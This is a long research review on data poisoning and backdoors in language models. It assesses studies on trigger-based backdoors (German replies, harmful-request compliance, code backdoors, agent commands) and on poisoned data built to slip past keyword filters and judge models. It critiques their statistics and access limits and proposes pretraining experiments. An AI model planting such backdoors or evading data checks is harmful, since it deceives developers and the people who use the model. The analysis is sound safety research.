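OpenAI's moderation system checks some fine-tuned models for harmful behaviour and disables those that fail. It blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models fine-tuned on the harmful-answer dataset. Bowen and colleagues find this partly reassuring because the system works, but they also take it as a sign that the models had learned the harmful behaviour.

That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often the system blocks models that have learned nothing harmful. If the system blocks 90% of the models that learned the behaviour and 1% of the harmless ones, a block is 90 times as likely for a model that learned the behaviour, which makes it strong evidence. If it blocks 30% of the harmless ones, a block is only 3 times as likely. Researchers could measure this false-alarm rate by fine-tuning models on data without any poison and counting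 how many are blocked.

After training on the political dataset, GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score and passed moderation, while moderation blocked GPT-4o mini trained on the same data. The system was evidently not applying a simple cut-off to political bias. It may have reacted to something else in GPT-4o mini's answers, or it may treat the two models differently.

Missing results would do little harm if the system blocked models at random. But its purpose is to block the models that behave worst, so the surviving results tend to come from models that learned less. Take two imaginary models, each poisoned at four rates:

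- The older model has no screening, and its scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.35.
- The newer model's true scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 0.6. Moderation removes every run above 0.6, which leaves 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4.

The newer model is much more susceptible, but the published averages would be 0.35 and 0.4. With a stricter cut-off of 0.4, only the 0.3 would remain, and the newer model would look safer than the older one.

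Missing scores could easily mislead a reader of the GPT results. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI does not appear to check fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Only these two older models therefore have scores on the harmful-answer dataset, and the two newer models, which matter most, can't be ranked against them. Comparing closed models with open ones has the same problem, because no company screens an open model that a researcher fine-tunes on their own computers. The size trend is unaffected, since Bowen and colleagues calculated it from the 24 open models alone.

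Counting each blocked run as zero doesn't fix the comparison. In the imaginary example, it would give the newer model an average of 0.2. That average measures how much harmful behaviour a customer can get out of the service. It doesn't measure how readily the model learns from poison, which is what matters if the poison arrives by a route without such a check. When measuring that, the accurate entry for a blocked run is "unknown", perhaps with the lowest and highest values it could have taken.

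### Fifty to ninety poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Souly and colleagues tested only one closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but varied the amount of clean data much more widely. Their main backdoor for this model made it answer in German. The clean examples were English questions with English answers. For the poisoned ones, the researchers added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with a German translation that the model had written itself, so that the German would be as close as possible to what it would produce anyway.

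They fine-tuned the model on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, going through the data once. At all three sizes, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. At the largest size, 90 examples are 0.09% of the data, well below 0.5%, the lowest dose in Bowen and colleagues' runs.

The range leaves room for some dilution. Suppose that the smallest dataset needed 50 poisoned examples and the largest 90, and that the required number grows as a power k of the dataset size. Then

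k = ln(90/50) / ln(100,000/1,000) ≈ 0.13

At that rate, each hundredfold increase in clean data multiplies the requirement by 1.8, and a dataset of 10 million examples would need about 160 poisoned examples. This growth is slower than the upper limit of 0.30 from the pretraining runs, but either rate would make little difference to an attacker.

There were few repeats. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, the researchers ran most settings twice and added a third run around the point where the attack starts to work. With 100,000 examples, which cost more, they ran 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples twice and every other setting once. The main chart's caption gives a median of five experiments per point, which doesn't match this account of the German runs. Concentrating the repeats where the results varied most was sensible, but a required count of 80 or 90 at the largest size would still be based on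 single runs, so readers can't distinguish a slight increase in the requirement from luck.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that makes it obey harmful requests. They kept only requests that the model refused without the trigger, so that they could attribute later obedience to the fine-tuning. The amount of clean data again made little difference.

The same model failed to learn the code backdoor from 100 poisoned examples. That backdoor may have needed more poison than the German one because the behaviour is more complicated, as sceptics of the 250-document result would expect, but the comparison can't settle how much complexity matters because the two studies also used different triggers and training settings. The German trigger was a distinctive phrase, while the code trigger was a change of year. Souly and colleagues trained on one example at a time with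 a learning rate they chose, and Bowen and colleagues left the settings to OpenAI. Changing the learning rate alone changed the required number of German examples several-fold.

### What a fine-tuning service leaves out

Customers of a fine-tuning service usually don't know how the provider trains on their examples. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI very likely used LoRA or a similar method. They suggest that this confined the German backdoor to a relatively small number of weights, which may be why a short corrective fine-tuning weakened it so much in a large model. The explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI can check it.

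Google Cloud has disclosed more about its service for Gemini models. In late 2025, a customer could choose an adapter size of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also 16 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If adapter size means the LoRA rank, a customer whose attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed could not tell whether the model was robust to the backdoor or the adapter was too small to hold it. In Lelle's experiment, lowering the rank from 16 to 8 roughly halved the attack success rate.

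Google Cloud says that supervised fine-tuning of a reasoning model leaves out the model's thinking process, and recommends turning thinking off or to its lowest setting afterwards. A researcher who follows this advice tests the model without most of its reasoning. This could matter because the backdoors in the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues were most persistent in models trained to reason before answering.

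A more basic limit is that customers start from a finished assistant, so their poison arrives after the developer's safety training. In an attack through the web, the poison arrives first and has to survive all later training. One advantage of starting from a finished assistant is that it already refuses harmful requests, so researchers can see a jailbreak backdoor at once. But a successful attack shows only that a model can acquire the backdoor at the end of training. Researchers can imitate later safety training by uploading more examples, as Souly and colleagues did, but they can't run the developer's own.

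Customers can't test pretraining poisoning on closed models, because they can't choose a checkpoint from the middle of training, add 250 documents to a corpus of trillions of tokens or compare the result with a clean copy. The 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo aren't directly comparable with those 250 documents. The data, the behaviour and the learning rate all differ, and a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 short answers is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so the lower count doesn't show that fine-tuning needs less poison.

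These limits hardly matter for a company that fine-tunes a closed model on outside data. It uses the same service as the researchers did, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs are direct evidence of its risk.

### The services are closing

Even this limited access is shrinking. OpenAI stopped letting new organisations create fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

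The models used in these experiments are also being retired. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of model retirements, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 that Bowen and colleagues used. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini will shut down on January 14, 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs for them. Fine-tuned versions shut down at the same time as the models they are based on. OpenAI says it may in some cases provide dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but an ordinary research group will not be able to repeat these runs, fill in the missing repeats or re-examine the poisoned models with a better test.

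The obvious weaknesses of the GPT experiments could have been fixed, but from January 2027 they will probably be permanent. Someone could have repeated the runs with 100,000 examples, varied the learning rate for the code backdoor, or fine-tuned all four models on clean data to see how often moderation blocked them.

The models available for fine-tuning were also well behind the best ones. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complained that supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4.1 for shutdown on the same day as GPT-4o.

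Google's service may now be the better opportunity. Google Cloud's limits allowed up to 10 million text examples in a dataset, a hundred times as many as in Souly and colleagues' largest runs. The file could be at most one gigabyte, so 10 million examples would average about 100 bytes each, enough for a short question and answer. It is less clear which models a researcher could use. In a 2026 forum post, *Allowlist request*, a customer who wanted to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported that only the 2.5 models appeared as options. The report covers only one account, and Google may have opened newer models to fine-tuning since.

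### Evidence from inside the companies

Developers face none of these restrictions on access. They can choose the training stage, control the amount of poisoned data, keep a clean model for comparison and inspect the weights afterwards. Published studies that a frontier developer took part in cover only some of what this access would allow.

Hubinger and colleagues, for example, used a Claude model in their 2024 study. Souly and colleagues say that its setting may be more realistic than their own for studying whether backdoors persist, because it involved larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their study does not cover pretraining, the stage that strangers can reach by publishing text on the web.

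The 250-document study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Researchers affiliated with Anthropic designed and ran the pretraining from scratch. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute designed and ran most of the experiments that resumed training from public Pythia checkpoints or fine-tuned existing models. Only the Anthropic experiments tested poison in a complete pretraining run, and the models they trained had at most 13 billion parameters and were not later trained as assistants.

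Even together, the two studies don't show whether a few hundred documents could give a large commercial model a backdoor that survives safety training. In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents had no effect after post-training, which is a reason not to assume so.

Developers also decide what to publish. A company that found a working backdoor in a production model would have security reasons to keep the details private, and a company that found none might not think the result worth a paper. A lack of publications, or a few published successes, is therefore a poor guide to how many tests companies have run or how those tests turned out. Ordinary safety evaluations would probably miss a backdoor, because their prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

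Accidental contamination could be more informative in one respect, because it involves a developer's real filters and post-training rather than simulations of them. Suppose a developer finds its finished model repeating the themes of some web documents, traces the behaviour to them and reports this. The text would have passed the filters, and its influence would have survived post-training. One well-documented case would show that a production pipeline doesn't reliably remove the influence of all the text that enters it from the web.

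The effect of contamination in a closed frontier model would be hard to quantify. The developer would need to know how many copies of the documents were in the corpus, when the model saw them during training, and whether other pages discussed the same material. Popular documents attract commentary, so the effective dose could be far larger than the number of originals. Retraining the model without the documents would show what they caused, but this is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Developers would also mainly notice conspicuous behaviour, so the known cases would provide little evidence about contamination that has a rare trigger.

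Bowen and colleagues' political dataset is a controlled version of this kind of accident. They designed it to represent a company that wants balanced training articles but collects a skewed set, with no attacker involved. At the highest rate, 100 one-sided examples among 5,000, the effect was large in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Unlike a real accident, the experiment has a known dose and a before-and-after comparison, but it leaves out the filtering, pretraining and later safety training that would make a real accident informative.

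### Models described as "frontier"

Loose use of the word "frontier" makes the evidence on closed models look stronger than it is. In the October 2024 abstract of their paper, Bowen and colleagues call their open models, which have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, "frontier LLMs" and also refer to "frontier GPT models". The version published in 2025 still calls the open models "frontier LLMs" and presents the GPT results under the heading "Data Poisoning in Frontier Models".

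In the earlier version, Bowen and colleagues write that the open model families have state-of-the-art or nearly state-of-the-art performance "for their respective sizes", which suggests they meant that a 1.5-billion-parameter model was among the best small models of its day. That is a fair claim, but the 2025 version drops the phrase, which makes it sound as if that model belonged with the most capable systems in the world.

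The paper's two main findings come from different groups of models. It found that larger models are more susceptible by fine-tuning open models with QLoRA. It found that commercial models are vulnerable by testing four OpenAI models, though some results are missing because moderation intervened. If both groups are called "frontier", a reader can easily merge the findings into a claim that frontier models become more vulnerable as they grow. The GPT results don't support that claim, and the only successful backdoor among them was in the "mini" model.

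Souly and colleagues are more careful, referring in their abstract to "large models", but even that term needs qualifying because the largest model they pretrained has 13 billion parameters. The only closed model they studied, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old when they published in 2025.

Models also stop being frontier models as newer ones are released. Bowen and colleagues could reasonably call GPT-4o one of the most capable models in 2024. By late 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 Luna as its replacement and had scheduled GPT-5, released a year after the GPT-4o version in the experiments, for shutdown on December 11. The political-bias result still stands for the models tested, but applying it to their replacements is an extrapolation.

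## Random seeds and differences between model families

In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor and GPT-4o did not. The cause may be a difference between the models or chance, because two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different attack success rates. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much chance contributes, and testing other model families shows whether a result depends on how one developer builds its models.

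### How many repeats there are

Several of the studies repeated their experiments. Souly and colleagues trained every pretraining configuration with three seeds and ran five experiments per point when fine-tuning Llama. Hu and colleagues used three seeds for every poisoned model in their main experiments, and Lelle used three for most doses close to where the attack starts to work.

Some results still rest on single runs, including those from Hu and colleagues' low-dose runs, which come closest to what an attacker could plant on the web. Bowen and colleagues mention no repeat runs in the 2025 version of their study, but they average each model's score over four poisoning rates, which reduces some of the effect of chance.

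The table shows the three results behind each of Hu and colleagues' main averages, measured as Pass@32 after all training stages. They published only the mean, the lowest and the highest result, which are enough to calculate the middle one.

| Trigger and model size | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.9 points |
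| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 0.3% | 2.3% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 4.8 points |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 3.8% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 10.5% | 8.5 points |
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 0.5% | 8.2% | 30.6% | 13.1% | 15.6 points |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 24.4% | 47.8% | 83.5% | 51.9% | 29.8 points |
| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 87.9% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 4.5 points |

With the ordinary string, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained with one seed issued the attacker's command on a quarter of the prompts, and one trained with another seed did so on more than four fifths. The recipe and amount of poison were the same.

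### How many seeds a comparison needs

Hu and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 prompts, which sounds like plenty of data. But more prompts only measure one trained model more precisely. They say nothing about how the next training run would turn out. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, τ the spread between prompts, n the number of runs and m the number of prompts, the uncertainty of the average is

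variance = σ²/n + τ²/(n · m)

A larger m shrinks only the second term, which is already small for the rare string at 4 billion parameters. With 1,000 prompts, the choice of prompts adds an error of about 1 point to each run, while the seeds differ by about 8.5 points. Testing on a million prompts would reduce the combined spread from 8.5 points to about 8.4.

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each of two groups to detect a true difference δ between them:

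n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 8.5, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 45 runs per group. For a 20-point difference, the formula gives about three, but it underestimates the number needed when groups are very small, so four or five is more realistic. For the ordinary string at 1.7 billion parameters, where σ is about 30, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 35 runs per group.

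These numbers are rough because three results are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Under the usual assumptions, the true value behind the 8.5 could be as low as 4.4 or several times higher than 8.5, so the number of runs needed could be about a dozen or several hundred instead of 45. Even if 45 is right, anyone is unlikely to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model that many times to settle a 5-point difference.

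Large effects can be established with far fewer runs, and several of Hu and colleagues' findings are large enough. At 4 billion parameters, poison written as ordinary prose gave between 87.9% and 96.7% with the ordinary string, while poison written as sample conversations gave between 1.4% and 5.9%. Seed variation could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Comparisons between training stages are also more reliable than they look, because each run is compared with itself. With the rare string, the best seed went from 22.5% after SFT to 20.0% at the end, and the lowest result went from 5.6% to 3.8%.

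The evidence that larger models score higher is stronger for the ordinary trigger string than for the rare one. Each trigger has three runs at each of three sizes, which makes 27 pairs of runs from different sizes. The larger model scored higher in 26 of these pairs with the ordinary string and in 21 with the rare string. If size made no difference, the larger model would score higher in at least that many pairs about 0.2% of the time for the ordinary string and about 6% of the time for the rare string. The trend for the ordinary string is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though this doesn't show what causes it, and the trend for the rare string is only suggestive.

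Hu and colleagues overstate their result when they write that attack success rises with model size in every configuration. For the rare string with sample conversations, attack success averaged 0.1%, 0.0% and 0.2% after SFT, and all three averages rounded to 0.0% at the end.

Their low-dose chart shows Pass@32 falling 25-fold, from 20.0% to 0.8%, when the poisoning rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. But the 20.0% comes from the best of the three main seeds. The fall is 13-fold when measured from the three-seed mean and about 5-fold from the worst seed. The attack clearly weakens at the lower dose, but these runs can't show how steeply.

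Seeds can matter even more before post-training. With the ordinary string, one of the 4-billion-parameter models issued the command on 85.0% of prompts right after pretraining, while the other two did so on 1.3% and about 4%. After SFT, all three were above 83%. A researcher who trained only one of these models and tested it before SFT could have concluded that the backdoor was strong or that it had barely formed, depending on the seed, and neither conclusion would have reliably predicted how the finished agents behaved.

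### Luck matters most near the threshold

Lelle trained 30 LoRA adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, to map the range in which the backdoor forms. The average attack success rate rose from 31.1% to 93.9% overall, but it fell from 78.9% with 21 poisoned examples to 68.9% with 22, then rose to 91.7% with 23.

The spread between seeds was greatest in the middle of this range. The standard deviation was 21.7 points with 22 poisoned examples and 2.4 points with 23, though each figure again comes from only three runs. By the formula above, detecting a 20-point difference between two models would take about 19 runs per group with 22 poisoned examples. With 23, four runs per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. Two studies with the same number of seeds can therefore differ greatly in reliability if one of them tests doses near the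 threshold.

Lelle attributes the spread mainly to which examples the attacker happens to poison. The design can't establish this, because a single seed sets the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. The distinction matters because an attacker can test different examples in advance and pick good ones, but usually can't control the developer's starting values or data order.

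Lelle also repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. With five poisoned examples, three seeds gave attack success rates of 3.3%, about 15% and 58.3%. With 15 examples, all three rates were between 91.7% and 100%, while the smaller model averaged 31.1%. That difference is much larger than the spread between seeds, so this is fairly solid evidence that the larger model needed less poison, though only for two sizes, one task and LoRA training.

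The results for Llama 3.2 1B are less consistent. Twenty-five poisoned examples had given Qwen 1.5B an attack success rate of 100%. On Llama, one seed gave less than a third of that rate and the other two were much higher, for an average of 70.6%. Someone who had trained only the low-scoring adapter would have reported that Llama resists the attack. The measurements were also unreliable because the test sets were small. One adapter scored 71.7% in one evaluation and 90.0% in another.

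### What differs between two families

Even if more seeds confirmed a gap between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it would be hard to say what caused it. The two models come from different developers and differ in pretraining data, tokenizer, number of layers and safety training, and somewhat in size. With only one comparison, any of these differences could explain the gap, a problem statisticians call confounding.

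These features could plausibly affect poisoning. A tokenizer may keep a trigger as one token or split it into several. The pretraining data determines what the model already associates with the trigger and the target. Architecture affects how quickly a model learns from a few examples. Safety training affects how much an attacker has to undo to make the model obey harmful requests. A distilled model may behave differently from one that learned only from text.

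Lelle found that the two families learned different backdoors from the same poison. The trigger was a short phrase citing a numbered technical standard. Qwen 1.5B learned to respond to citations of that series of standards. New citations of the same kind triggered the backdoor 92% of the time, compared with 20% for similar citations of other authorities. The two Llama adapters with a strong backdoor instead learned to respond to the first word of the phrase, a common preposition. Prefixes that began with this word triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time, and other prefixes about 5%.

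Comparing attack success rates on the original trigger can miss a large difference between the models. Llama's backdoor would go off by accident much more often in ordinary use, which makes it easier to notice. A tester who tried other citations of the same series would see a much weaker effect in Llama than in Qwen.

### The regression behind the size trend

The best-known attempt to separate size from family is the open-model study by Bowen and colleagues, who used QLoRA to fine-tune 24 models from eight families: three generations of Llama, two each of Gemma and Qwen, and one of Yi. (The earlier preprint counts 23 models, but its regression results are identical to the third decimal place.) For each of the three datasets, they fitted

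score = α_s + γ_p + β · log N + error

The score measures how much of the harmful behaviour the model gained from fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. The term α_s is a constant for each family s, γ_p is a constant for each poisoning rate p, and β is the size trend.

The family constants are called fixed effects. A regression that includes them compares each model only with others in its own family. Suppose family A has models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that score 0.2 and 0.3, and family B has models with 20 and 80 billion parameters that score 0.6 and 0.5. When size quadruples, the score rises by 0.1 in family A and falls by 0.1 in family B, so the regression finds no trend, and the constants account for the gap between the families. Without the constants, a single line through all four points would rise steeply, which would suggest that larger models are easier to poison.

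Fixed effects remove every difference that is the same for all sizes in a family, such as a shared tokenizer, but not differences that change with size. If a developer distils only its smaller models, or trains its larger ones with less data per parameter, the effect becomes part of the estimated size trend. The formula also assumes that the trend is the same in every family.

The table gives the results after five passes through the data, converted to the change in score for a tenfold increase in size. A score of 1 means the strongest harmful behaviour. The last two columns give the researchers' separate estimates for Gemma-2.

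| Dataset | All families | Published p-value | Gemma-2 | Estimated probability that Gemma-2's trend is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | +0.15 | 0.001 | −0.15 | 96% |
| Political bias | +0.09 | 0.022 | −0.32 | over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | +0.06 | 0.129 | −0.03 | 64% |

These effects are moderate. From 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the average trend is an increase of about 0.24 in the score for harmful answers and about 0.09 in the score for the code backdoor. The dataset closest to the web poisoning problem has the weakest trend.

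The p-values also make the results look more certain than they should. Results from the same family may share peculiarities, so the researchers grouped the results into clusters when they calculated the uncertainty of β. This method allows results within a cluster to be related but treats the clusters as independent. It works well with many clusters, but tends to underestimate the uncertainty when there are few, because it then has little independent information from which to estimate the variation.

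The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers clustered the data. The text says by model, which gives 24 clusters, but the caption of the results table says by family, which gives eight. The published p-values match a calculation that assumes many clusters. If there were eight, a simple correction would raise the p-value for harmful answers from 0.001 to about 0.02, which is still significant, and the one for political bias from 0.022 to about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. If the clusters were models, the correction would be small, but the calculation would ignore peculiarities that models in a family share.

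In the preprint, Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the size trend depends on the poisoning rate, by adding a term that multiplies log N by the logarithm of the rate. They found no consistent pattern. After five passes, the trend for political bias was stronger at lower rates, and the other two datasets showed no significant change. This is weak evidence against the idea that the size trend disappears at small doses. But the rates ran only from 0.5% to 2%, and even the lowest is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned Souly and colleagues' largest model. The researchers also warn against reading too much into the result.

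The regression still clearly improves on the earlier evidence. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary of the 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, poisoned models misclassified about 40% of the texts at 770 million parameters and nearly 100% at both 3 billion and 11 billion. Because both larger models scored near the maximum, the experiment couldn't show any difference between them. With only three sizes, scores unrelated to size would also rise in perfect order one time in six by chance.

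*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) covers a similar number of models, 21, but poisons preference training instead of SFT. It found that a larger parameter count does not in itself make a model more resistant. This is a weaker claim than Bowen and colleagues' conclusion, because it would also hold if size made no difference. *PoisonBench* also found that the effect of the poison grew log-linearly with the poisoning rate, without the sharp threshold that Lelle saw.

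### The reversed trend in Gemma-2

In Gemma-2, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues noticed this after looking at the results for all eight families, so the apparent difference may be noise. Even if all eight families had the same true trend, noise in the estimates would make one come out lowest, and that estimate would probably be too low.

The researchers corrected for this with a shrinkage estimate, which pulls each family's slope towards the average of all families. In simplified form,

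corrected slope = w · (measured slope) + (1 − w) · (average slope)

where w is close to 1 if the slopes really vary a lot between families and close to 0 if most of the variation is noise. The slopes for Gemma-2 in the table are the corrected ones, and they are still negative for all three datasets. The preprint reports that a second method of correction agrees.

The reversal is therefore probably real for harmful answers and political bias, but uncertain for the code backdoor. Probabilities such as 99.9% are somewhat doubtful, however, because the families contain only three models each on average. Two points define a straight line, so three models leave only one point's worth of information to judge how well the line fits. Without repeat runs, a single odd result in the smallest or largest model could tilt the line considerably.

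Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible causes, distillation and an unusually weak smallest version, and the second has some direct support. They report that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 is more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the larger versions may have ordinary robustness. Both explanations could be true, since distillation could have made the small model vulnerable. Defenders would have reason to imitate the larger models if they were unusually robust, but a weak small model would only show them what to avoid.

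Without Gemma-2, the trend becomes statistically significant for all three datasets after every pass through the data, except for the code backdoor after the first pass, where it is borderline. Bowen and colleagues are open about this calculation, but it only weakly supports their conclusion. Dropping the one family that doesn't fit the trend, after seeing the results, will almost always make the rest look more consistent. Excluding Gemma-2 would be fair only if there were good reason to think that no frontier developer trains models the way Google trained it, and frontier developers don't publish enough to check that.

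One reversal in eight families is also too little data to estimate how common reversals are. Even if these eight were a random sample of all families, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about half. They aren't a random sample, since all eight are open models released in 2023 and 2024.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from Google's newer Gemma-3 family, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, to favour each of 30 public figures in turn, using the same data and settings at each size. The attack affected more of the 30 targets in the larger models, which is the more usual pattern. This attack is very different from Bowen and colleagues', so the result does not show that the Gemma-2 reversal was a fluke, but the reversal does not seem to be a general feature of Google's open models.

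### Poison that crosses families

Phantom Transfer is also the most informative test so far of whether one poisoned dataset works on different model families. The researchers told a teacher model to love a certain person, country or religion and to keep its answers short. The teacher answered ordinary prompts from a public instruction dataset. The researchers then deleted every answer that referred to the target, first with about 100 search patterns per target and then with another model as a judge. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. They fine-tuned student models on it and asked each one 50 variations of a question about its favourites.

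The method builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it, such as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers, which passed on a preference for German. Subliminal learning mostly fails when teacher and student come from different families. Draganov and colleagues report that when earlier researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect dropped almost to zero. The usual explanation is that the signal depends on details of the weights that only models with the same starting point share. That would limit an attacker to families whose base model they can obtain, which would rule out most closed frontier models.

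Phantom Transfer describes an attack that worked across model families. Data from Gemma-3 changed the preferences of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and OLMo-2, and the attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher when the target was Stalin, perhaps because it refused the role. The signal also survived when another model reworded every answer. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in answer to 60% of the questions after training on the reworded data, compared with 80% after training on the original data with a random tenth of the examples removed. So the signal probably lies in the choice of content and framing rather than the exact words. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all these models learned similar associations from similar pretraining text, but they have not identified the features responsible.

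The strength of the attack was much harder to predict. The table shows how often three more student models named the target after training on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3. Models trained on clean data never named it.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Qwen3 was the most susceptible of the three families for one target and the least susceptible for the other. It is 90 points higher than Gemma-4 in the first column and 26 points lower in the second. If each family had a fixed level of resistance, the difference between the two would be about the same in both columns.

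Some of these differences could be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues say that computing costs limited their significance tests to averages over many runs, so they give no estimate of the spread between seeds for these three students. The 26-point gap is well within the range that seeds alone produced in experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Lelle. The 90-point gap is larger than any spread between seeds in either study, so at least that gap probably reflects a real difference between the models.

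A model's existing opinions may explain part of this variation. In the tests with 30 public figures, the attack tended to work better on people the model already preferred, although the pattern was loose and noisier in the largest Gemma-3 model. These opinions come from pretraining data and safety training, so they would differ between model families and between targets.

If this is right, no model family is the most resistant in general. A ranking for one target or behaviour may not apply to another, and a benchmark that tests each family on a single behaviour could rank them almost arbitrarily. Likewise, a family's fixed effect describes how it responded to one dataset and can't be used to predict how it will respond to another.

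How well the backdoor version worked also depended on which target was the trigger. With half of the 50,000 training examples poisoned, prompts that mentioned Reagan made all four main students favour Catholicism. The attack worked much worse in reverse, when mentions of Catholicism were meant to make the students favour Reagan.

The results in Phantom Transfer also differ from Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes. When Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 to favour Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were about as effective as 4,000 among 10,000. The poisoning rate was 40% in both cases, so doubling the poisoned examples made little difference when the clean data doubled too. The kind of prompt also mattered. The model named the target more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers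 to open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of poisoned answers to more ordinary prompts.

These results come from one student and one target, but they fit the idea that clean data weakens poison by competing with it. This preference has no trigger, so every clean answer trains the model to write without it. If an attack of this kind needs a fixed share of the data, the most practical attacker would be a supplier who provides a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, because no one could plant close to 40% of a pretraining corpus through the open web.

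## Experiments that would settle the question

Five experiments could show whether poisoning a frontier model takes a nearly constant number of documents or a nearly constant share of the data, and for which behaviours. Researchers have already called for parts of these experiments, usually in a sentence or two. The doses, costs and decision rules below are this report's own.

The cost estimates assume that each GPU performs 300 trillion operations per second and costs $2 per hour. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model trained in Switzerland, gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in about 6 million GPU-hours, or about 310 trillion operations per second per GPU. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the $2 rate for its own 32-billion-parameter model. Real costs would probably be higher. The Apertus figure leaves out failures and downtime, and the 1.376 million GPU-hours that *Buy versus Build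 an LLM* (2026) lists for the Olmo model imply only about 240 trillion operations per second.

### A size ladder beyond 13 billion parameters

The obvious next step is to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which keeps the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. This would take about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 29 times as much as the 13-billion-parameter run. That amounts to about 540,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $1.1 million. Hu and colleagues say that confirming their size trend at production scale needs larger pretraining budgets than theirs. For them, "the most consequential open question" is whether persistence follows any known scaling law.

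The experiment would vary model size and the amount of clean data, while keeping the gibberish behaviour, the format of the poisoned documents and the mixture of clean text the same. The mixture matters because clean data can strengthen the effect of poison as well as dilute it. In one experiment in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating a grading script, with a prompt that made passing the script the only goal. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before training. The rate under the same prompt rose to 16% when clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data.

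Each model could carry six different triggers, planted with 100, 150, 250, 400, 600 and 1,500 documents respectively, so that a single training run shows how the effect varies with the number of documents. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they inserted several texts into one model's training data, varying how many times each appeared. The triggers might interfere with each other, so a few of the smallest models should carry only one to check for this.

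If larger models are also trained on more data, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The plan below therefore adds 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens as the 70-billion-parameter models. Comparing the added models with the other 7-billion-parameter models shows the effect of data, and comparing them with the 70-billion-parameter models shows the effect of size.

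| Parameters | Tokens | Runs | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 5,400 | 110,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 3 | 19,000 | 56,000 |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2 | 540,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 | 54,000 | 330,000 |

The total is about 1.8 million GPU-hours, or $3.6 million. Post-training every model would add about 6%, based on the proportions in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs.

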